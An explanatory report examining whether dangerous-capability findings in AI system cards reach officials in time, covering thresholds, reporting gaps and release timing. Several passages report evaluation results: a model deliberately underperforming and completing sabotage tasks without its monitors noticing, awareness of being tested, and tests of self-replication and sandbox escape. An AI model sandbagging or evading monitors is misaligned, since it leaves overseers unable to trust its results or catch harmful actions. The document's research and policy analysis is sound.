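# Do dangerous capability findings in AI system cards reach decision makers?

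## What system cards are, and when a warning counts as received

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document in which an AI developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually when it releases the model. Since 2023 the cards for the most capable models have included findings on whether a model can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether it can act on its own in harmful ways. Anyone can read these findings, but few readers can do much about them. Those who can include ministers, banking supervisors and engineers who run parts of a power grid. A finding works as a warning only if it reaches such people in a form they can use and early enough for them to act.

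### From model card to system card

The format began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers release a record of one to two pages with each machine learning model. Mitchell and colleagues were concerned about errors that came to light only once systems were in use, as when commercial face recognition made disproportionately many mistakes on darker-skinned women. On a model card, the developer would state what the model was and was not for, an idea inspired by warning labels on food and toys, and would break down test results by group, such as age or skin type. The paper included two examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. It listed policymakers among the readers, who could learn from a card how a system might succeed or fail in ways that affect people.

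The system card widened the subject from the model to the product around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product interact. OpenAI had used the name before it released GPT-4, since its *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to a card for an earlier image generator, DALL·E 2. The *GPT-4 System Card*, released with the language model in March 2023, set the pattern. In a footnote, OpenAI said that both model cards and system cards had inspired the document, and that it would often look at the whole system, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

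The content of the cards also changed. A card of the 2018 kind shows where a model performs badly. OpenAI reported many such weaknesses for GPT-4, including invented facts and social bias, but it also reported abilities that might make the model dangerous. More than 50 outside experts had probed the model. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's cyber skills were not vastly superior to those of earlier models, but that it continued a trend towards making some steps of a cyberattack cheaper. GPT-4's card covered twelve subjects, and this finding appeared between privacy and "risky emergent behaviors", ahead of economic impacts and users' overreliance.

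The GPT-4 card ran to about 60 pages, and some cards in 2026 exceed 200. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers cybersecurity tests and includes long assessments of the model's behaviour and welfare. Not all developers use the same format. Google favours model cards, Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes", and Meta has a library of 22 system cards, most of which explain how Facebook and Instagram rank content, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues found.

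A system card serves customers, researchers, journalists and officials at once, and it is unclear whether anyone designed it as a warning. OpenAI's stated aim in 2023 was to motivate further work on measuring and reducing risk. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a tool that does research on the web, aimed to support a public conversation about making very capable AI safe. Neither statement singles out a government agency as the intended reader.

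### Dangerous capability evaluations

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Developers often run it on a version of the model without its full safeguards to learn the worst case. Before launching deep research, OpenAI tested both the product and a version that lacked the extra safety training and never went on sale.

The usual test in cybersecurity is a "capture the flag" exercise. The tester hides a string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system such as a web application, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the string. OpenAI uses exercises at high school, college and professional level. In biology, OpenAI asks the model about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong and checks whether it answers as well as experts do. Some of these questions require practical knowledge that experts seldom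 write down.

Autonomy is harder to score. Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. The tasks included setting up a language model on a new server and hiring people through the website TaskRabbit to do small jobs, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI harms. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet replicate on its own.

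OpenAI describes its capability test scores as a lower bound, since better prompting or further training could bring out abilities that its testers missed. Scores can also be too high. A model that can browse the web may find the published solution to a capture-the-flag exercise, and the tester must decide whether to count that as a success. A percentage alone therefore means little to an outsider, so developers translate their results into levels.

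### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The levels come from a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could help novices create known threats. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a new threat comparable to those US health authorities rank as most dangerous, or if it could automate the whole process of making one. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks for attackers by automating operations from end to end, and Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to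 those who could fix them) without human help. In these two areas, a model that reaches High must have strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt development until it has safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 2026 has four thresholds. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace the rare experts a team would need to make new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and responsibility to plausibly carry out sabotage leading towards a catastrophe. The fourth covers automated research, and Anthropic would consider it reached if, for example, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive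 cost. Cybersecurity has no threshold of its own.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not unconditionally promise to follow those recommendations alone. It also now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which overlaps with the system cards but assesses the company's overall risks.

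In practice, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold depends more on judgment than on measurement. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy changes that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Readers comparing two system cards therefore need to know which version of the policy applied to each.

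### Who can act on a finding

Frameworks mostly govern what the developer does, though a few commitments involve outsiders. For instance, if a model reaches the threshold for new weapons, Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share recommendations on detection and response with policymakers. But a developer cannot patch a hospital's software or guard a laboratory's stock of pathogens. That work belongs to decision makers, the people and bodies able to act on a finding.

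| Decision maker | What it can do with a finding |
|---|---|
| Legislator | Question companies and officials at hearings; fund agencies; pass laws |
| Minister or head of government | Give orders to agencies; summon company executives; change priorities |
| Regulator, including financial authorities | Demand information; inspect; set requirements for the firms it supervises |
| Security agency | Compare the finding with secret intelligence; alert operators; issue technical guidance |
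| Operator of critical systems | Patch software; disconnect exposed equipment; replace old systems |

An operator can often start acting on a finding within hours, while a legislature may need a year or more, so the same finding can reach the operator in time but the legislature too late.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a government recipient must be able to keep sensitive information secure, understand it technically, and respond to it impartially, which requires authority, resources and independence. Few bodies have all of these, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that cyber findings might go to cybersecurity agencies and biological findings to biosecurity agencies. They would also send evidence of dangerous capabilities to independent experts and to other developers, who can check their own models for the same capabilities.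 Government evaluators, the state bodies that test models, can supply some of the technical expertise that a minister's office lacks.

### Five stages from publication to action

A warning has to be published, noticed, understood, believed and acted on, and it can fail at any of these points. OpenAI gave one such warning in its *Deep Research System Card* of 25 February 2025, writing that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to gain this ability soon. It also encouraged others to prepare, for example by strengthening physical security around dangerous materials.

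Publication is the easiest stage to establish, because the evidence is a dated public document that contains the finding. However, a published finding can be so vague, or give so little detail, that a careful reader could not find a warning in it.

Evidence that a decision maker noticed a warning could be a citation in a government report, a line in a briefing paper or a mention at a hearing. Page views and press coverage are weaker evidence because they do not show who was reading. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials in 1941 had plenty of signals of Japanese intentions, including decrypted diplomatic messages. But the signals were mixed with a mass of irrelevant and contradictory material, which she called noise, and stood out clearly only after the attack. The biology passage in the deep research card comes after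 long passages on privacy, bias and hallucination. An official with several such documents to read each month also has to pick out warnings from other material, though on a smaller scale.

Someone who can restate a finding correctly has understood it. A senator who asks why a model helps novices, when earlier ones helped only experts, has understood the biology warning. A garbled restatement suggests that a warning was noticed but misunderstood. In August 2026, SC Media, a trade publication for security professionals, ran a brief, *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), that relayed another outlet's account of Anthropic's latest Risk Report. The brief described "Threat Model 1" as catastrophic harms such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses the heading "Autonomy threat model 1" for misaligned AI in high-stakes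 settings, a different danger with different remedies. Security readers had noticed the report, but some would have misunderstood it.

The decision maker then has to believe the finding. Doubt can be reasonable, because a company may gain from making its product sound powerful or safe, and outsiders can seldom check its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader see whether the company softened or withheld unfavourable results. It concludes that publication alone cannot support well-founded trust, and recommends outside auditors with access to confidential material. An agency shows that it believes a finding when it repeats the finding in its own name or plans its budget around it. A request for an independent test is more ambiguous, because it shows that the agency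 takes the finding seriously enough to spend money on it but is not yet convinced.

The last stage is action, and the best evidence of it is a step the decision maker would not otherwise have taken, such as an order to agencies, an emergency patch or a new rule. Decision makers may believe a warning and still not act on it. "Surprise Despite Warning" (1980), by the political scientist Richard Betts, found that victims of sudden attacks had often been warned but had responded too slowly. Leaders waited for better evidence or feared that mobilising would be costly or provocative, and earlier false alarms had made them less responsive. A documented decision to do nothing also counts as a response if someone weighed the finding first, even if the decision turns out to be a bad one.

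### Warning time and response time

A warning can pass every stage and still come too late. Warning time is the interval between a decision maker learning of a capability and attackers being able to use it:

warning time = t(attackers can use it) − t(decision maker told)

The second date is the day the decision maker learns of the finding, which may be well after publication. Response time is how long the decision maker or defender needs to act, including the days spent working out what the finding means and whether to believe it. A warning is sufficient only if the warning time is at least as long as the response time.

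In an invented example, a developer finds on 2 March that its new model can break into a type of controller that runs water pumps. It publishes the finding in a system card on 16 March, when it opens the model to selected customers. An official at the national cybersecurity agency reads the passage on 30 March. On 1 September another company releases an open-weight model with the same ability. Anyone can download and run its files, so attackers can use it from that day.

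The warning time is 155 days. The response time is 170 days, because the agency needs 20 days to check the claim and write instructions, and the water companies then need 150 days to patch or replace their controllers. The warning therefore comes 15 days too late. If the official had read the card on the morning it appeared, the warning would still have come one day too late. A private call from the developer on 2 March would have given the agency 183 days, 13 more than needed. If the developer had released the model to everybody on 16 March and attackers had got round its safeguards the same day, the warning time would have been minus 14 days.

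In a real case the agency would know when it read the card and could estimate how long repairs would take. It is harder to predict when attackers will gain the capability, because that depends on how well the safeguards hold after release, whether someone steals the model, and how quickly other developers catch up, including those who publish their models' files. Officials have to guess at that date when they decide how fast to move. Defenders have more control over the response time, which they can shorten in advance by keeping inventories of old equipment or agreeing who may give which orders. A rough early forecast, like OpenAI's "on the cusp", can be more useful for these preparations than an exact result on release day.

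### The problem of attribution

A government that reacts to a finding may have learned of it somewhere other than the system card. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's warning about its upcoming models in December 2025. The story gave capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, so a legislator could have quoted those numbers without opening a card. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in a post on its website that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. At the end of November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model while it strengthened safeguards against hacking, an announcement covered in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

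Companies also go to decision makers directly. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes researchers who turn technical findings into evidence for decision makers in national security, policy and industry. Such briefings may leave no public trace, so an agency that seems to have reacted to a card may have learned of the findings weeks earlier, and one that never mentions the card may know more than the company published.

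An explicit citation is the clearest evidence that a finding reached a decision maker through a system card. Without one, a reaction may include a detail that appeared only in the card, which suggests that someone read it, perhaps an adviser or a journalist. Dates can rule a card out, since an order signed before the card was published cannot have come from it. If a minister mentions dangerous new models in a week when a system card, a company post and several news stories all appeared, the remark is evidence that the finding reached the minister, but it doesn't show which source it came from.

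## How a test result becomes a published finding

A developer makes several choices before it publishes the result of a dangerous capability evaluation. It picks the test, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is inconclusive, its staff use their judgement. They then remove sensitive details, word the conclusion and decide where to put it in the system card. People outside the company see only the choices that it writes down.

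*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, such as whether a system card includes a sample question and whether it reports human experts' scores. Because some criteria are alternatives, at most 23 apply to any one test. The criteria cover how a test is reported, not how good it is, so a developer could do well by clearly describing a poor test.

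Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM reporting standard to three cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one card gave some or all of the information required by 16 of the 23 criteria, and no card gave any for the other seven. Scores for individual tests were lower. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria on any test, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23, and OpenAI met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The grading required judgement, and all three graders had helped write the standard, which did not exist when the cards came out. But they let the companies dispute the grades, and they chose cards that were among the most detailed of their time, so other cards were probably worse.

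### Choosing the test

Different versions of the same test can give different impressions of a model's progress. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, tests whether a model can work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a version with one right answer per question, on which o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran its recommended version, which requires the model to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of the system card would have seen no progress in virology, although the harder version showed a clear gain. OpenAI was hardly concealing this, since it stated which format it had used and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out. Still, as Reed and colleagues point out, few readers would have known that the format mattered.

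Readers may not know what the questions in a private test were about. Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4's results on 33 questions about biological weapons without printing an example, so an outsider could not tell whether the model had recalled facts or planned something difficult. None of the three cards included a sample question.

Developers also retire tests. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their results no longer show which is more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview leaves out the biology tests that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated. Anthropic dropped two more, one because expert testing had replaced it and the other because of problems with the tasks and scoring. These reasons are sensible, but dropping tests makes it harder for an official to track a capability from one card to the next.

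### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends on the tools, time and instructions that testers give it, and on whether its safeguards are active. Testers use the term "elicitation" for getting the best performance out of a model. In biology, Anthropic tested several versions of Mythos Preview, including one without safeguards against harmful requests, and reported the highest score on each automated test. For the main cyber tests, Anthropic used the default effort setting and switched off extended thinking, though the model had a separate tool for thinking between steps. The biology scores are therefore probably closer to a worst case than the cyber scores are.

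The software setup used in a test can greatly affect the result. On a task that involves making a piece of code run faster, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard setup and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup to eight hours of work, so the model passed that mark only with the experimental setup. Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup with the standard setup.

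A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers did not try hard enough to elicit it, or that safeguards blocked it. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of the cards often cannot tell which. Reed and colleagues found no card that fully described how testers tried to elicit the model's abilities. Anthropic does warn that outside testers' cyber results for Mythos Preview are a lower bound, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

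### Comparing the score with a threshold

Most readers need a comparison to make sense of a score, and human experts are the most familiar one. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's chemical and biological scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, an official would learn much more from reading that the model is about as good as an expert than from reading that it is better than the previous Gemini.

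Anthropic gives readers more help in the Mythos Preview card, where it sets a threshold for "notable capability" on each biology test. On virology questions with images, experts averaged 22.1%, Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos Preview scored 57.4%. In a separate trial, biologists with PhDs used one of the two models to write a procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin it. The threshold was an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The 12 biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for the 10 using Opus 4.6.

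The model therefore passed one mark easily and missed the other. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes its threshold for known weapons, and applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. That was cautious, but a reader can't tell which results would have led to a different decision. None of the three 2025 cards specified what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong.

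### Judgement when tests are saturated

Anthropic used to describe many of its tests as "rule-out" evaluations. A developer can rule out a danger if the model fails at something the dangerous work would require, but learns less if the model succeeds, because the real work involves more than the test.

Mythos Preview exceeded the top human thresholds on all of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule anything out. It relied on other evidence instead, including the trend in the model's scores and staff reports. The scores had risen faster than before, which Anthropic attributed to advances by human researchers. Anthropic also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. It found that each contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or of a different kind.

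Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It acknowledged that its basis for this conclusion was hard to explain to others. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi questioned how high the threshold was. Anthropic's technical staff had estimated in a survey that the model made them about four times as productive, and the company thought that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Outsiders can dispute that reasoning, but they can't repeat the survey or watch the model at work inside the company.

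### Removing sensitive detail

Some details could help an attacker. A sample question about weapons might contain useful instructions, and a description of an unpatched software flaw might show where to look. Even saying that a certain approach looks promising could lead people to try it. McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers should sometimes leave such material out.

Anthropic redacted parts of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview card, because some of the text could increase the risk of misuse and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's technical staff and an internal team that stress-tests the report can read the full version, and the company promised access to some external reviewers. It asks reviewers to say whether the redactions are appropriate. The commercial reason is weaker from the public's point of view, since a company might also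 prefer to hide a poor test.

Developers can keep details from attackers and still share them with governments. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the missing details to an independent body, such as a government evaluator, and print a statement from that body in the card. Reed and colleagues were willing to count such a statement towards a criterion. This arrangement would let someone without a stake in the product check the evidence, though a water company or a legislator would still have only the public version. Developers can also withhold less from the public. For example, they could publish one sample question with its dangerous parts blacked out, which would show readers how hard a test is without giving away the rest.

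### The cyber finding in the Mythos Preview card

The Mythos Preview card is about 245 pages long. An official who read only the abstract, on page 3, would learn that the model showed "a striking leap" in test scores, that Anthropic had decided against general release because of this, and that a few partners were using the model for defensive cybersecurity. The official could guess that the danger involved hacking, but the abstract contains no cyber score and does not mention zero-days or the kinds of software at risk.

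On page 10, Anthropic attributes its decision to withhold the model largely to the model's cyber skills. It describes the danger most clearly on page 14, where it reports that the model can find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Further down the same page, Anthropic concludes that overall "catastrophic risks remain low". That conclusion covers known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold. In a footnote on page 13, Anthropic explains that the framework did not require it to withhold the model. thezvi thought readers should find this gap alarming. An official who relied on the overall conclusion on page 14 could easily think that it covered cyberattacks too.

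The test results are on pages 47 to 53, less than 3% of the card, while the assessment of the model's welfare takes up 39 pages.

| Test | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 35 capture-the-flag challenges | 100%, with 10 attempts at each | Score shown only in a chart | 48–49 |
| CyberGym | Reproduce known flaws in open-source software (1,507 tasks) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 49–50 |
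| Firefox 147 | Turn known browser crashes into working attacks (250 attempts) | Exploits four distinct bugs; score shown only in a chart | Exploits one bug, unreliably; score shown only in a chart | 50–52 |

Anthropic considers Cybench too easy to be informative, so the perfect score is the least useful of these figures. The CyberGym result looks like steady progress. The biggest change was in the Firefox test, since in earlier work Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts. However, Anthropic ran the test without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can reach, so a success was not the same as taking over an ordinary user's computer.

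Page 53 of the system card has the results that matter most to people who run networks. In outside tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed on a simulation of operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes such as power generation. It also found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Anthropic does not name the testers in this passage. It refers readers to a separate blog post for real-world findings, and thezvi skipped the card's cyber section as the wrong place to look.

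### The "Critical" finding in the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a seven-point safety overview, and the first point is the cyber finding. OpenAI writes that the model meets its Critical threshold, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover previously unknown flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step. A minister's adviser could understand this explanation without having read OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI also published the seven points as a separate page, *Safety overview* (2026), so people can read them without opening the full card.

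The overview describes what OpenAI did to protect the model, but it contains no cyber score, example of an affected system, estimate of how likely the safeguards are to fail, or advice for those who might have to defend against the model. Some scores were public elsewhere. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported 100% on one test of exploiting software flaws and 42.4% on another.

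The overview's other warning, its fifth point, is that OpenAI had become less able to catch misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. In tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. This warning is much harder to follow than the cyber finding, and an official might have to ask someone to explain it, because OpenAI used terms such as "monitorability", "sandbagging" and "steganographic CoT reasoning".

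Short versions can also lose caveats. In the card, the point about Astra's improved alignment ends with a sentence directing readers to the limits of the tests, including the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. The separate page lacks that sentence.

### Different words for the same danger

Anthropic and OpenAI describe similar cyber abilities, but their conclusions sound very different.

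| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and browsers by itself | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance |
| Cyber threshold reached | None exists in Anthropic's framework | "Critical" |
| Release | Selected partners only | Broad, with limits on advanced cyber work |

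An official who looked only at the thresholds would think Astra far more dangerous, but the release decisions alone would suggest the opposite. Biology thresholds are a little easier to compare because Anthropic's "CB-1" and OpenAI's "High" both concern help for people without expert training, though this isn't clear from the names. Companies also change what their terms mean. Anthropic used "AI Safety Level" for both thresholds and sets of safeguards until February 2026, and has since used it only for sets of safeguards.

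The phrase "cannot rule out" is useful as an alert, but an official can't tell from it whether the odds that a model has crossed a threshold are one in ten or nine in ten. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) used the phrase about Astra and the Critical threshold. It could have meant that the model had probably crossed the threshold, or only that the tests were too weak to show that it hadn't. In the September system card, OpenAI wrote that the model "meets" the threshold.

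Developers seldom give odds. Anthropic calls the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from misaligned behaviour by Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In its risk update, it gives a rise of at least half in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of what it would consider a very large increase. Without the starting likelihood, a reader can't tell how large the resulting risk would be. Developers may reasonably fear that a number would look more exact than the evidence allows, but a wide range would avoid this and still give an official more information than "very low".

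The wording can also change after publication. Three days after releasing the risk update, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of a monitoring system rather than the whole system. Six days after releasing the Astra card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Both companies listed the changes openly, but anyone who had briefed a minister from the first version would have passed on a stronger claim.

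### How complete the reporting is

Several groups have studied reporting on a larger scale, though mostly on tests of general ability. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, and much of the score is unrelated to dangerous capabilities. On testing, the index found that companies tended to publish results but gave little detail on method. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the tests, which matters because a model trained on the answers can score higher than its ability warrants.

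*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The missing setting was often the limit on answer length or the one that controls randomness, so this does not show that the scores were wrong. Developers and outsiders had both reported results for 180 pairs of model and test. For these pairs, the developers supplied none of the settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6%.

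Cross-checking is also rare. Only 1.8% of model-test pairs had results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues compared 181 groups of scores from different organisations, and in about half of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Safety tests did better in one respect, since fewer than 1% had results only from the developer.

A better reporting form would not solve every problem. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers and found three recurring complaints: outsiders can't repeat the tests, can't easily find or understand the results, and have no clear way to challenge them. They designed a short standard card and filled it in for existing models. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, they had to enter "N.A." for both safety tests and outside risk assessments.

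### How non-specialists read the cards

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that model cards would help policymakers and regulators decide what to ask about a model. No published study seems to have tested whether officials or legislators understand system cards. The closest is *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022), which covers model cards rather than system cards. The researchers interviewed 10 experts and then 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The participants thought aloud while exploring different designs, including an ordinary card and one that let them try out the model.

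Crisan and colleagues concluded that ordinary cards mainly suit people with technical expertise, and that plain language, visual cues and warnings make cards more accessible. A policy researcher thought the ordinary card was fantastic for an engineer but was unsure what the engineer's client would need. Another expert wanted more than definitions: "Help me understand why this matters." Both experts were discussing a short card for a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. A 245-page card on a model that can break into computers is much harder for an official to understand.

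Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. All the policy specialists stressed the need for clear takeaways, because policymakers have little time to piece together technical results. In response, the researchers built a summary view with a plain-language description of what a test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. Participants liked it, but that does not show that they understood it. A better test would be to give some officials the Mythos Preview abstract and others the Astra overview, and ask each group to explain what the model can do.

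## When system cards appear, relative to release and internal use

Several times in 2025, developers published a system card weeks after customers got the model. In 2026, the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra came out on release day, but the developers' staff had already been using the models for weeks or months. Either delay gives people who rely on the card less warning.

### The delays in days

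In the table, "outside access" means access for customers or partners, not safety testers, who often get a model earlier. An asterisk marks a date that was generally reported at the time but doesn't come from the developer's card or announcement. The two columns on internal use cover only the two 2026 models, because Anthropic and OpenAI publicly discussed their internal use.

| Model | First known internal use | First outside access | General release | System card | Days from outside access to card | Days from internal use to card |
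|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | – | 2 February 2025* | 25 February 2025* | 25 February 2025 | 23 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 25 March 2025* | 17 June 2025* | 16 April 2025* | 22 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 14 April 2025* | 14 April 2025* | None* | No card | – |
| Grok 4 | – | 9 July 2025* | 9 July 2025* | 20 August 2025 or earlier | Up to 42 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | None | 7 April 2026 | 0 | 42 |
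| GPT-6 Astra | By 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | From 4 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | At least 28 |

These six models are not a random sample. The 2025 cases are well known partly because critics complained about them, so the table can't show that the whole industry became more punctual.

OpenAI released deep research to Pro subscribers first and published the system card 23 days later, when it widened access. Fortune (2025) cited the card as an example of one that was not timely. The card contained the "on the cusp" warning about biological threats. It also reported that deep research was the first model OpenAI had rated "medium" for cybersecurity risk. Under the framework then in force, OpenAI could release only models rated medium or below, so a rating one level higher would have barred the release.

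The Grok 4 case may be worse. xAI released the model in July 2025, and the model card's header reads "Last updated: August 20, 2025". An earlier version may have existed, so the delay was at most 42 days. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the model's expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. On text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's developer interface and 71% in the web version, both far above the human experts' average. The card says xAI added filters against biological weapons requests but doesn't say when, so readers can't tell whether they were in place at release.

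### Why cards come late or not at all

Developers usually time the card to a release, but they can disagree with outsiders about what counts as a release. Google called the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", although the public could already use it. The card came out 22 days after that version and 62 days before the general release in June. Anthropic, by contrast, published a full card for Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. It was the first time Anthropic had published a card without making the model generally available.

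What counts as a new model is similarly unclear. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model. The question also arose with deep research, a new product built on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. In September 2026 OpenAI covered later products by adding appendices to the existing Astra card. It added one on 22 September about two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another on 29 September about dots, its always-on agents powered by Astra. An official who read the card on 3 September would have to go back to it to find them.

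Competition probably plays a part too, though it is harder to document. A company that delays a release for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with Astra, even though OpenAI had by then delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that, given the short testing time and the high rate of awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

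### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Journalists noticed the missing Gemini card before legislators did. On 2 April 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the card a week later, and the first version did not mention external testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, according to the timeline in *Open Letter Background Information* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI.

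On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that Google had signed these voluntary commitments at an international summit in 2024. The signatories of the letter included Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary. In a statement on the page for PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), Browne warned of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. The page now lists 63 parliamentarians.

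PauseAI argued that Google had violated the spirit of one commitment by publishing its first safety report almost a month after the public got access to the model. It also accused Google of explicitly violating another commitment by not saying whether governments had taken part in the testing, even when reporters asked.

Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google confirmed to Time magazine that AISI had received the model only after the March release. A government evaluator that gets a model after release can still find problems, but it can no longer ask the company to fix them before release.

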